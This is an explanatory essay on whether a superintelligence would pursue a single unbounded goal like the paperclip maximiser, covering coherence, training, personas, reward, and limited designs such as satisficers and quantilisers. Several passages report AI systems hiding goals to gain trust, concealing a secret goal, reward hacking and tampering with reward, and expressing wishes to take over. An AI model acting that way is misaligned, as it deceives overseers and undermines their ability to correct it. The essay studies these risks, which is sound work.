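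An obvious reply is that the robot's utility function is absurd. It is as long as the list of movements it describes, and no sensible training process would produce it. Developers usually grade a system on its results, so one that runs in circles would score badly. Shah accepts much of this. He expects that a machine designed with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But these claims about people and training do not follow from the theorem. Someone still has to explain first why the machine would care about outcomes in the world, when it might instead care about following a procedure or obeying a rule.

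In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies to Shah that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect some push towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, acknowledges in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that this push is compatible with any behaviour, since an agent could always prefer its actual history to every other.

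If the metal buyer notices that it is losing money, it can stop the loss by reversing any one of its three preferences. Steel comes first if it reverses its preference for aluminium over steel, copper if it reverses steel over copper, and aluminium if it reverses copper over aluminium. All three rankings are consistent, and the wish to avoid the pump doesn't favour any of them. Similarly, a machine with a dozen conflicting aims could become consistent by deciding how much each is worth in terms of the others. It would still have a dozen aims, and some or all of them might have limits.

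So the machine is under pressure to be consistent, at least where inconsistency wastes something it cares about. But consistency alone does not make a goal simple or unlimited. The pressure may also be weak when correcting an inconsistency would use more resources than the inconsistency wastes. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggests that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. However, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues which found that language models break the axioms less when they reason for longer.

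### Persistence learned in training

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building AIs capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. They say an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

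Persistence makes a system more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each step has a 5% chance of producing an obstacle. A system that gives up at the first obstacle will finish about 0.6% of the time, while one that overcomes nine in ten obstacles will finish about 61% of the time. If developers reward finished tasks, training will strengthen whatever makes the second system keep going, even if the developers never set out to build a persistent machine.

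*"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"*, an essay about the book, illustrates the trait with a caricature of Elon Musk. His engineers explain why none of the available plans will work. He spends a weekend with textbooks and comes back with a way round most of their objections, and the rockets fly in nine months instead of the three he wanted. Sable, the book's fictional AI, causes so much trouble largely because it is relentless in the same way.

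Training could also leave a system with a goal that nobody intended, as in Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story. People evolved a separate desire for hot meals, rather than one overriding drive to have descendants from which they could work out that hot meals would help. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another part of the supplement, that such a drive can be useful for a task without matching it exactly. Once the creature becomes very clever, it may find ways to satisfy the drive that no longer serve the original purpose.

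These arguments give good reason to expect capable machines to be persistent while they work, but weaker reason to expect them to have a lasting objective. Suppose a factory machine is trained on separate orders, for paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday. To score well, it has to pursue each order persistently and then drop it. A lasting preference for paperclips would lower its score every Tuesday, unless it understood that it was in training and hid the preference. The machine might learn a more general goal, such as maximising the number of orders filled, or it might learn only to do whatever the current order requires, and its scores would look the same either way.

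Realists tend to leave out systems that push towards some outcome in many circumstances but don't take every good opportunity to bring it about. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* calls these pseudo-agents. A pseudo-agent that pushed towards making paperclips might run a factory well for years and never consider taking over a steelworks, even if this would clearly lead to more clips. One reason to expect machines like this is that maximising a utility function takes a great deal of computation.

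Systems can also plan without pursuing anything themselves. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds a good route but doesn't drive the car. Critics answer that Google Maps works inside a model of the roads that people gave it. A generally intelligent planner would have to build its own model of the world, and any good model would include the fact that money and power help with almost everything. That is true, but the planner may still use this fact only when somebody asks for a plan. The more serious worry is that if people carry out plans they can't understand, it makes little practical difference that the machine isn't carrying them out itself.

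A chess program could cause harm without having any lasting goal in the wider world. Suppose it explores so many lines of play that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system shuts down other programs to free some, and the chess program then plays better. If training rewarded the better play, the program might learn to use up memory early in each game, without any knowledge of the other programs. This supports the warning that hard optimisation has side effects, but it is very different from having the goal of filling the universe with won games.

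### Simpler minds, simpler goals

Neither consistency nor persistence explains why a machine's goal would be as simple as making paperclips. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a possible explanation while trying to put Yudkowsky's idea of the squiggle maximiser into terms that made sense to him. He wanted to show that the idea is plausible and did not claim to endorse the argument.

The argument starts from a view of intelligence as the ability to find patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can remember "a cat" and a few details instead of the colour of every pixel. Scientists do the same on a larger scale when they replace a mass of observations with a law. More intelligent minds therefore compress what they know into simpler representations. If a mind represents its goals much as it represents everything else, its goals should become simpler too.

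Ngo then asks which goals are simplest. One candidate is a goal that the machine can score piece by piece and add up. A machine can count the squiggles in each tiny volume of space and total them, but it makes no sense to ask how much justice there is in a cubic micrometre. A simple goal would also apply very widely, because restricting it requires extra definitions. To maximise squiggles in one room, for example, the machine would need a definition of the room that settles whether doorways and cupboards count, which it would not need if the goal covered everywhere within reach.

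Training might not prevent this, even though developers wouldn't reward a machine for making squiggles. A machine that understood its situation might behave well to gain the developers' trust. It would then behave much the same whatever its goal was, so training would do little to protect a good goal from the pressure to simplify. The machine could even start with good values and gradually lose them without acting any differently.

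Ngo compares this with what happens to some utilitarians, who think we should do whatever produces the most welfare. One version of the theory lists many things that make a life go well. A simpler version counts only whether people get what they want, and an even simpler one counts only pleasure. At the extreme, a few people want to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Once scientists knew which small brain circuit produced the most pleasure, making hedonium would be much like making squiggles.

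The comparison is weak evidence. Most philosophers reject the theory that only pleasure matters, and Ngo agrees that most people who say they believe it aren't fully committed to it.

The argument also has problems. A more intelligent mind may represent each thing more simply but represent many more things. People seem to have more complicated goals than dogs, and dogs have more complicated goals than single-celled organisms. Good compression also keeps what matters, so a machine that finds a shorter way to store the goal of curing patients should still want to cure patients. Ngo replies that beliefs and goals can't be cleanly separated, since wanting something often feels like believing that it would be good. That may be true of human minds, but it doesn't show that compressing a goal would usually change it.

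Ngo himself points out that extreme compression makes knowledge hard to use. In principle the laws of particle physics determine all of chemistry, but a chemist who worked only from those laws would struggle to predict an ordinary reaction. A machine that has to act quickly needs representations that are easy to use as well as short.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have a single objective. Ngo says it works equally well for a machine with many goals, as long as some of them resemble squiggles. This might not matter much in practice, because a machine whose goal was to fill the universe with several useless things would be about as dangerous as one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

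The argument also doesn't make the goal strictly unlimited. An early version of Ngo's essay said that the simplest goals would have no upper bound, but he changed this after another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, objected that unbounded utility functions break the rules of rational choice. Suppose a gamble offers a ½ chance of 2 clips, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds one clip to the expected number, so the total is infinite. A machine that counted every clip equally would give up a guaranteed billion clips for a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing, or for any smaller chance above zero, which breaks the continuity axiom. The problem disappears if the number of clips has a ceiling, such as the number that all reachable matter could make, but that ceiling wouldn't protect people, since they are made of that matter too.

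### Goals that wear away in copying

A machine that began with a fixed objective might also fail to pass it on. Arun suggests that natural selection could turn paperclip-making into a useless habit. The same reasoning applies to any goal that diverts resources from copying. Suppose the number of machines with the full paperclip goal grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation, while the number of variants that make fewer clips doubles. If one machine in a million is initially a variant, variants will make up half the population after about 270 generations. Some variants might keep the goal in name only, for example by making smaller paperclips to save metal.

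Arun thinks the result depends on whether a central controller enforces the goal. If one does, the machines might cooperate as selflessly as the cells of a body. But copying errors would still occur, and some machines would go rogue, much as cells become cancerous. The controller would destroy many of them and tolerate others that would take more resources to hunt down than they consumed. Over time, the survivors could become just elusive enough to escape.

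A controller of machines could compare each new copy's software with the original and scrap any copy that differed. This would catch simple errors but work less well if the machines had to keep learning, because learning changes them.

Patience might be a better defence, since a paperclip maximiser loses so little by waiting. If the machines spent their first few centuries only copying themselves, they would multiply as fast as any variant, so the variants would remain one in a million. The variants would gain an advantage only when the faithful machines started using metal for clips, and by then the faithful machines could have used their much greater numbers to get rid of them.

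## The case that a superintelligence would have many goals, loosely held

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks people who predict a single-minded superintelligence have paid too little attention to existing AI systems. In a long essay on the dangers of AI, published on 26 January 2026, he directly attacks the idea behind the paperclip maximiser. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, which include this attack.

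In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an argument, which he says is at least twenty years old, that training a model on many kinds of task, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, teaches it to seek power. Power helps with all of these tasks, so the model learns to seek it in general, and then seeks it in the real world at people's expense. Amodei thinks this argument mistakes a vague story about incentives for a proof. One hidden assumption, he says, is that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose their actions purely by the consequences.

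Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations from human writing, and that later training seems mostly to select among these rather than create a new goal. This later training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve. A model that ran a paperclip factory might buy steel because that is how factory managers get it, without ever weighing buying against stealing.

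Amodei still calls misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability. He rejects only the claim that theory shows it to be inevitable or even probable. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players, or it might have a power-hungry personality. Models also become more coherent as they learn to complete longer tasks, so a strange motive could last long enough to do great harm. Amodei thinks the faults in the simple story should make people worry less about that story and more about behaviour nobody has foreseen.

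### How training forms a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, explains where humanlike motives could come from. A language model first learns to predict how pieces of human writing continue, which is called pre-training. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story convincingly, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. With enough practice, it can play a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. In post-training, developers then train it to write the replies of one character, a helpful assistant, and reinforce the replies they like. On this account, which the researchers say is not original to them, post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already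 play.

Each training example is then evidence about who the character is. Suppose the model at first treats the character as 99% likely to be an honest programmer and 1% likely to be a malicious one. An honest programmer leaves an unrequested security hole in 1% of answers, and a malicious one in 50%. Developers then train the model on an answer with such a hole.

- Honest: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099
- Malicious: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

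The probability that the character is malicious rises to 0.005 ÷ 0.0149, or about 34%. A second such answer raises it to about 96%.

The numbers are invented, but researchers have seen the effect. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code, the models did not become broadly malicious. An honest programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the examples were no longer evidence of malice. The calculation accounts for both results, though Marks and colleagues think a strict version of it is too strong.

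The paperclip maximiser is now one of the characters a language model can play. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, using half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model's continuation named the goal as "making paperclips" and included a plan not to mention them. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. More likely, the model treated its character as an AI and gave it a fitting secret from stories about AIs. The goal was very loosely held, since half a sentence was enough to elicit it. It could still be dangerous in a model that stayed in character and had the power to act.

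Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also supports the idea that motives can shift. It identifies patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery. These traits fluctuate while people use a model, and training can change them in ways developers don't expect.

Anthropic tries to use the same process to produce a good character. It trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and personality of a good AI and gives reasons for them. Marks and colleagues also favour adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They cite a study in which an assistant behaved better when its training text included more descriptions of good AI behaviour, and worse when it included more descriptions of bad behaviour.

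### Goals that belong to no character

The assistant character may not explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues describe one view in which the model is like an operating system and every goal belongs to the character running on it. On the opposite view, an alien agent with its own goals is only playing the assistant and might one day stop.

Less dramatically, the system might learn a simple way of switching between characters. If developers trained it to keep users engaged, it might play whichever character held each person's attention, even though none of the characters had that aim. A system trained to raise paperclip output could play a hard bargainer with suppliers and a charming salesman with customers. Each character would have ordinary human motives, but the system as a whole would still push towards more paperclips.

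In one odd result, a model's preferences affected text in the user's voice. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a puzzle about dice and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. In many variations of the test, the version before post-training usually gave the two sides about equal chances. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle where a model's goals are.

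They expect training to reuse characters where it can, because this is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But learning from scratch is possible, as AlphaZero's self-taught chess shows, and much more post-training would give such goals more opportunity to develop. The three found their account no less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether this will last. Amodei's case has the same limitation. His evidence comes from models heavily shaped by human writing, and later training might shape a superintelligence much more than it shaped them.

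### Reward and what a system wants

Even heavy training on a single measure need not produce a machine that wants to maximise it, as the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and receives a numerical score, the reward. The reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Reward for picking up rubbish, for example, strengthens the routines for recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away. If developers reward a machine for every paperclip, it will acquire whatever habits and preferences led to reward, and these need not include a desire for reward or for as many paperclips as possible.

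Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, later reviewed this argument using evidence from language models up to about 2025. Some readers thought that models that cheat had refuted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cut corners, and a model might write the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner replies that such a model has found an unintended way to pass the test, which doesn't show that it wants the score for its own sake. If it did, it would reliably give up completing the task to get the reward. A model normally rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would skip the pizza if it could get the reward without it. In the experiment Turner cites that comes closest to testing this, researchers gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward program, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

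Turner thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a system early in training would not yet have learned about reward, and so could not come to value it then. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, including text that says clever AIs are always trying to get it. They might apply this stereotype to themselves. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward-seeker unless developers push it in that direction.

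His argument removes the simplest reason to expect a single goal, the assumption that a machine will want whatever its developers measure. It does not show that the machine's preferences would be varied or mild, since a machine that spent all its training making paperclips might well come to want paperclips very much.

### Intelligence as a set of services

In an older proposal, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI needs to be an agent with motives at all. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually model it on an idealised human decision-maker, and suggested that very advanced AI could instead take the form of many separate services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded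 time.

A paperclip company might get its sales forecast from one AI service, its machine designs from another and its delivery schedule from a third. Each could be far better than any human at its own job without having a goal about how many paperclips exist. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of AI technology, but not central to it.

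Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that his general model still fitted "quite well", although the technology had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

Later agents fit Drexler's model only in part. In early 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. He expects a powerful AI to take on almost any task, work on it alone for hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Each task could still have limits, as Drexler proposed, but the copies would all come from one model, so a bad motive in that model could affect every service at once. Some customers will also want work without clear limits. An owner who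 only wants more money, for example, has a reason to prefer one agent that will earn it unsupervised.

### Whether anyone assumed a single goal

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls Amodei's account of his opponents a clear straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that people discussed a superintelligence with one goal because it is easier to explain, and that a machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would give exactly the same results. Mowshowitz adds that power is especially useful for an agent that isn't yet sure what it will want. An agent that tried to be virtuous, rather than judging everything by its consequences, might also conclude that it should become more powerful.

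The charge is partly right, because the argument Amodei describes starts with training on many different goals and so can hardly depend on the model having only one. The coherence theorems also allow a perfectly consistent agent to have any number of goals. But Amodei was also objecting to the assumption that a model pursues its goals in a clean, calculating way, and Yudkowsky's reply keeps that assumption. His hundred-goal machine still maximises expected utility, using one utility function with a hundred parts, whereas the factory manager who buys steel out of professional habit does no such calculation.

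Mowshowitz expects this difference to disappear. He thinks messy psychology is a way of coping with limited abilities and will fade as those limits do, just as it fades when people become advanced enough in a particular field. This is plausible for mistakes, but less clearly so for goals. A chess grandmaster wastes fewer moves than a beginner, but she may care just as much about her family and about playing fairly.

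### Clips and staples

A small example can test Yudkowsky's claim about the number of goals. Suppose a machine can turn 100 tonnes of steel into paperclips and staples, and its utility is ln(clips) + ln(staples), with both measured in tonnes. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra tonne of a product adds less utility than the last. The machine therefore has a strong reason to make some of each.

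If the machine makes *c* tonnes of clips and uses the rest of its 100 tonnes of steel for staples, its utility is ln(*c*) + ln(100 − *c*). Moving a little steel from staples to clips adds utility at a rate of 1/*c* and loses it at a rate of 1/(100 − *c*). These rates are equal when *c* is 50, so the machine divides the steel equally.

| Clips (tonnes) | Staples (tonnes) | Steel left over (tonnes) | Utility |
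|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 6.80 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.82 |

The machine also uses all the steel, because another tonne of either product always adds some value, however little, and unused steel adds none. With a million tonnes, it would make half a million tonnes of each. A machine with a hundred goals of this kind would split the steel among them and still use it all. Having more goals changes what the machine makes but gives it no reason to stop, so Yudkowsky is right on this point.

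A machine can have two goals and act on only one. If a clip is worth 2 points and a staple 3, however many the machine has made, and both need the same amount of steel, it will make only staples. Yudkowsky uses these weights in his illustration, but he has the value of each product level off at a different rate, so the machine would turn to clips once it had enough staples.

### A concern for people among the goals

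The number of goals does matter if a longer list is more likely to include people. Suppose the machine's utility is ln(clips) + *k* × ln(resources for people), where *k* is the strength of its concern for people compared with its desire for clips. It maximises this utility by giving people *k* ÷ (1 + *k*) of all resources. If *k* is 1, people get half. The Earth's sunlight is about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output, so a concern for people less than a billionth as strong as the desire for clips would be enough to leave it to them.

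This depends heavily on the logarithm, which makes the first small share for people extremely valuable. A machine that counted every clip equally would leave the Earth its light only if it valued doing so more than all the clips it could make with the energy (about 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> in the earlier example), so a very weak concern for people would have no effect.

Yudkowsky thinks an uncontrolled list of goals has practically no chance of including the right kind of concern, whether it has one item or a thousand. He compares this to monkeys at typewriters, where a hundred are effectively no more likely than one to produce Shakespeare. If each goal independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being the right kind of concern, the chance that a hundred goals would include at least one would be about one in 10,000, but it would be about 63% if each had a 1% chance. The disagreement is mainly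 about how likely each goal is to be a good one.

Learning from human writing should raise that chance. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that something can become much more likely and still be very unlikely. A monkey that had learned which letters usually follow which would still never write *Hamlet*. But language models have learned far more than letter patterns, and characters in human writing often care about other people, so a model is surely more likely to learn such concern than the monkey is to write *Hamlet*. It is harder to know whether the concern would be of the right kind, since a machine that enjoyed human company might keep a few hundred people to talk to and use everyone else's resources for paperclips.

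### Weak, local and short-lived goals

Even a machine with no concern for people might leave much of the world alone if it held its other goals loosely enough. But a loosely held goal doesn't restrain a machine when nothing competes with it. If we divide the clip-and-staple machine's utility by a thousand, its ranking of plans stays the same and it still uses all the steel.

A machine with a weak goal stops pursuing it only if it also cares about something else. Suppose another machine gets 10 × ln(*x*) points for making *x* tonnes of products, and loses a point for each tonne of steel it takes from other people. The tenth tonne is worth slightly more than a point and the eleventh slightly less, so it stops at ten, however much steel there is. A reluctance to steal or to act without permission could have this effect, and humanlike motives include many such reluctances.

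Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for an easygoing machine. In his essay about sunlight on MIRI's website, he imagines an AI that escapes from OpenAI into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He argues that companies want AI that can cure cancer, which requires the persistence that training tends to strengthen. He is probably right about persistence, but a persistent scientist can still refuse to steal equipment. Companies have a strong commercial reason to train away laziness but less reason to train away scruples, especially those that reduce their legal risk.

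A local goal, such as keeping one factory busy, might also limit a machine. MIRI's essay argues, much as Ngo does, that limiting a goal in space, time or effort makes it more complicated, so training is unlikely to limit every goal a machine has. If a machine ends up with a hundred uncontrolled goals, at least one will probably be broad enough that a little more energy always helps, and that one is enough for the machine to seek all the Sun's energy. Having more goals makes this more likely. If each goal has a 99% chance of being local, the chance that all hundred are local is only 37%.

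These calculations treat each goal as independent, but the evidence about characters suggests that goals come in groups. Training on insecure code changed the models' attitude to people in general, as well as how they programmed. A model with a modest character might therefore have limits on nearly all its goals, while one with a ruthless character might have none. The number of goals would then matter less than which character the training selected and whether that character lasted.

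Short-lived goals are closest to Drexler's services. A machine that cares only about finishing today's order has no use for solar collectors that will take decades to build. It might still seize whatever it could reach today, like the impatient ruler in Thompson's model. People who give the machine a new order each morning can choose not to. But if they let it choose its own work, a short-lived goal of keeping the factory busy could lead it to set the same goal again the next day.

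## Whether a limited goal would make a machine that stops

An owner who needs a million paperclips could ask for a million instead of as many as possible. This would be a bounded goal, which a machine can fully meet. Once it has met its only goal, the machine seems to have nothing left to do, but Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that it might keep working on a huge scale. His argument is strong for some ways of writing the limit and weaker for others.

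### A cap and an exact target

With a cap of one million clips, each clip up to the cap adds to the machine's utility and later clips add nothing. If a million clips have a utility of 1, half a million have 0.5 and two million still have 1. Under an exact target, which is stricter, one million clips have a utility of 1 and any other number has 0.

Neither function includes an instruction to stop. The machine still takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, and it can never be certain that it has made a million clips, because it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. Bostrom therefore thinks it might always expect slightly more utility from continuing than from stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of a machine that wants only ten paperclips. Even when it seems to have them, it always expects more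 utility from trying to become more certain than from doing nothing. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, because the machine turns most resources into equipment that serves its goal, which harms people.

The two kinds of limit lead the machine to build different equipment. Under a cap, extra clips do no harm, so the machine can make more in case the first million don't exist. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that they don't, and the same independent chance for a second million. Making both reduces the chance of having none to one in 100 million, so an owner who asked for a million may get several million.

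If the goal were an exact number of clips, one extra clip would spoil the result. The machine would make the right number and put its remaining effort into checking the count, with better cameras, more computers and perhaps other machines to check the cameras and computers.

### What another recount is worth

Suppose a machine with an exact target is 99.99% sure that it has succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.9999. Counting the clips again makes success more likely only because the machine can correct any mistake it finds. If a recount would catch nine in ten mistakes, it would raise the chance of success to 99.999% and the machine's expected utility by 0.00009.

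If the recount has no downside, the machine should do it, then the next one, which gains 0.000009, and the one after that. The gains become tiny but never reach zero, and the machine has no other goal to pursue instead. If each recount also subtracts 0.0001 from utility, however, the machine does the early ones and then stops.

| Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain | Worth a cost of 0.0001? |
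|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.009 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0009 | Yes |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.00009 | No |

If the machine is 99.99% sure it has met its goal, even a perfect check could add only 0.0001 to that probability. Filling a planet with computers to do the checking could add no more than that, so a very small penalty would be enough to stop the machine from doing it.

But a machine whose utility depends only on the number of clips loses nothing by using other people's electricity. Designers could subtract some utility for each unit of energy it uses, and a reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* suggests limiting the energy it uses or the matter it moves. The designers would then have to decide whose energy use to include. If they count only the machine's own use, it can keep that low by persuading someone else to do the recount, or by building a second machine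 whose use isn't counted.

Another reader would tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. He thinks anyone who can specify the paperclips should be able to specify the rest. This is too optimistic, since almost anything the machine does disturbs the world a little. Buying steel, for example, raises its price for somebody else. The designers would have to say which disturbances matter, which is much harder than saying what counts as a paperclip.

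Sometimes the machine would have a reason to hold back that its designers didn't build in. If it seized a data centre to check its count, people might fight back and destroy the clips. Even a 1% chance of this would lower its chance of meeting its goal by about 0.01, a hundred times more than perfect certainty about the count could add. A machine that people can still resist therefore has good reason to leave the data centre alone. Bostrom's worry applies mainly to a machine powerful enough to expand with almost no risk.

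### Deadlines

Designers could also limit the goal in time. If the machine's only goal is to have a million clips in a warehouse at midnight, nothing it does after midnight can affect the result, so it then has no reason to recount. It could still do damage before midnight. A request for a million clips "as soon as possible" would not work as well, because the machine could deliver them quickly and then spend centuries checking that it had.

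A machine with a target of a million clips every year always has a reason to avoid a dangerous fight over this year's count, because losing could stop it from making clips in later years. But it also always has a reason to secure steel for all those later years, unlike a machine with a single deadline.

Developers might be able to train for short horizons as well as specify them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "myopic" training, which ignores anything that happens beyond a fixed time and so gives a system no incentive to learn elaborate long-term schemes. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which such training, combined with approval of each step, prevented language models from cheating over several steps. In one of their examples, the model writes tests and then code to pass them.

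These limits make a machine less useful. A machine told to make a million clips will still make a million if orders double, so the owner has to know in advance how many the business will need. A machine whose goal covers only today will not build a factory that takes two years to pay for itself, unless someone breaks the project into daily tasks and checks that together they complete it.

### A machine that accepts good enough

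A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that is good enough, instead of looking for the best. People often choose this way, for example when they rent the first decent flat they see. A satisficing machine seems to avoid Bostrom's problem, because it can decide that it is sure enough and leave the clips alone.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) sets the standard in terms of expected utility. Its satisficer assigns one unit of utility to each clip and needs an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten clips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it does not need to recount them or make more.

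Armstrong then points out that a satisficer that can rewrite its own code has an easy way to reach its standard, which is to turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser find a plan. A maximiser for the same utility function will do at least as well in expectation, except where other agents punish it for being a maximiser. Rewriting itself may also be simpler than working out a detailed plan for making clips.

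A commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example in which the satisficer has to do this. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and is a contestant on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, because nine is good enough.

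- Stay a satisficer: (½ × 8) + (½ × 9) = 8.5
- Become a maximiser: (½ × 8) + (½ × 10) = 9

Only becoming a maximiser meets her standard, so she rewrites herself before the toss.

Sally has this problem only because she judges each decision separately. If she could choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the nine clips and would not have to rewrite anything. A satisficer also does not *need* to become a maximiser if it can already reach its standard by ordinary means. Armstrong answers that becoming one would still be an acceptable option, so nothing rules it out.

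A more basic problem, and the real one in Armstrong's later view, is that the definition leaves most of the machine's behaviour open. Suppose a satisficer can meet its standard by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else, but it could also write an enormous Harry Potter story first, or send out a second machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, as long as somebody presses the button in time. All of these plans meet the standard, so the machine's choice depends on the order in which it thinks of them, or on its designers' rule for breaking ties.

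A tie-breaking rule can bring maximisation back. If the machine takes the fastest acceptable plan, it is maximising speed, and it may ignore anything that would slow it down. If it takes the acceptable plan that uses the least energy, it has the accounting problem that arose with recounts. A satisficer might also choose, as the simplest plan, to build a maximising helper, which might keep going after the satisficer has met its goal.

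The standard can also be too lenient. A 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> clips gives an expected total of ten, which meets a standard of nine even though the machine will almost certainly make none. If the designers cap the number of clips at nine before taking the average, the gamble's average falls to almost zero and the machine prefers a certain nine clips. But a machine that seeks the highest capped average is again a maximiser, so it has a reason to recount its clips to become more certain that it has made nine.

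A satisficer also gives its owner less than it could. It may settle for a factory that wastes half its steel if that factory meets the standard. The owner can raise the standard, but needs to know roughly what safe plans can achieve. If the best ordinary plan makes ten million clips and the owner asks for a billion, only extraordinary plans will meet the standard.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

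The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another kind of limited machine, the quantiliser, in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts with a list of ordinary actions and the probability of each, based for example on what human factory managers do. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with common actions still more likely to be picked than rare ones.

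Suppose human managers would choose among 10,000 plans with equal probability. Nearly all are harmless and make between zero and a million clips, spread evenly. One plan is a catastrophe that makes far more clips than any other. A maximiser would certainly choose it. A quantiliser with *q* set at 1% picks at random from the 100 plans that make the most clips, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the catastrophe.

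| How the machine chooses | Average output from harmless plans | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 plans | about 500,000 | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10% | about 950,000 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1% | about 995,000 | 1% |
| Best plan only | none | 100% |

The machine gets most of the benefit from the top 10%. Narrowing to the top 1% adds about 45,000 clips but makes the catastrophe ten times more likely.

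The same reasoning gives a general limit on harm. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes an exact version of the rule. A quantiliser divides the ordinary probability of each plan above the cut-off by *q* and gives every plan below it a probability of zero, with an adjustment for ties. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. The expected harm, which is the sum of each plan's harm multiplied by its probability, is then at most 1/*q* times the ordinary expected harm. This holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

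*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. Someone who searched as hard as possible for the highest-scoring apple might pick the rotten one, if something about it made it score well.

The limit applies to each choice separately. If the machine quantilises at 1% every day for 100 days, with an independent 1% risk of catastrophe each day, its chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Designers could instead have it choose one plan for the whole period, but they would then need to know how likely ordinary managers are to follow each long plan.

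*Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy list of ordinary actions would come from. Someone also has to choose the cut-off. A higher cut-off keeps a smaller fraction of the plans, which gives better results but a weaker guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the cut-off as given for a quantilising agent and leaves as an open question when an agent could adjust it from experience.

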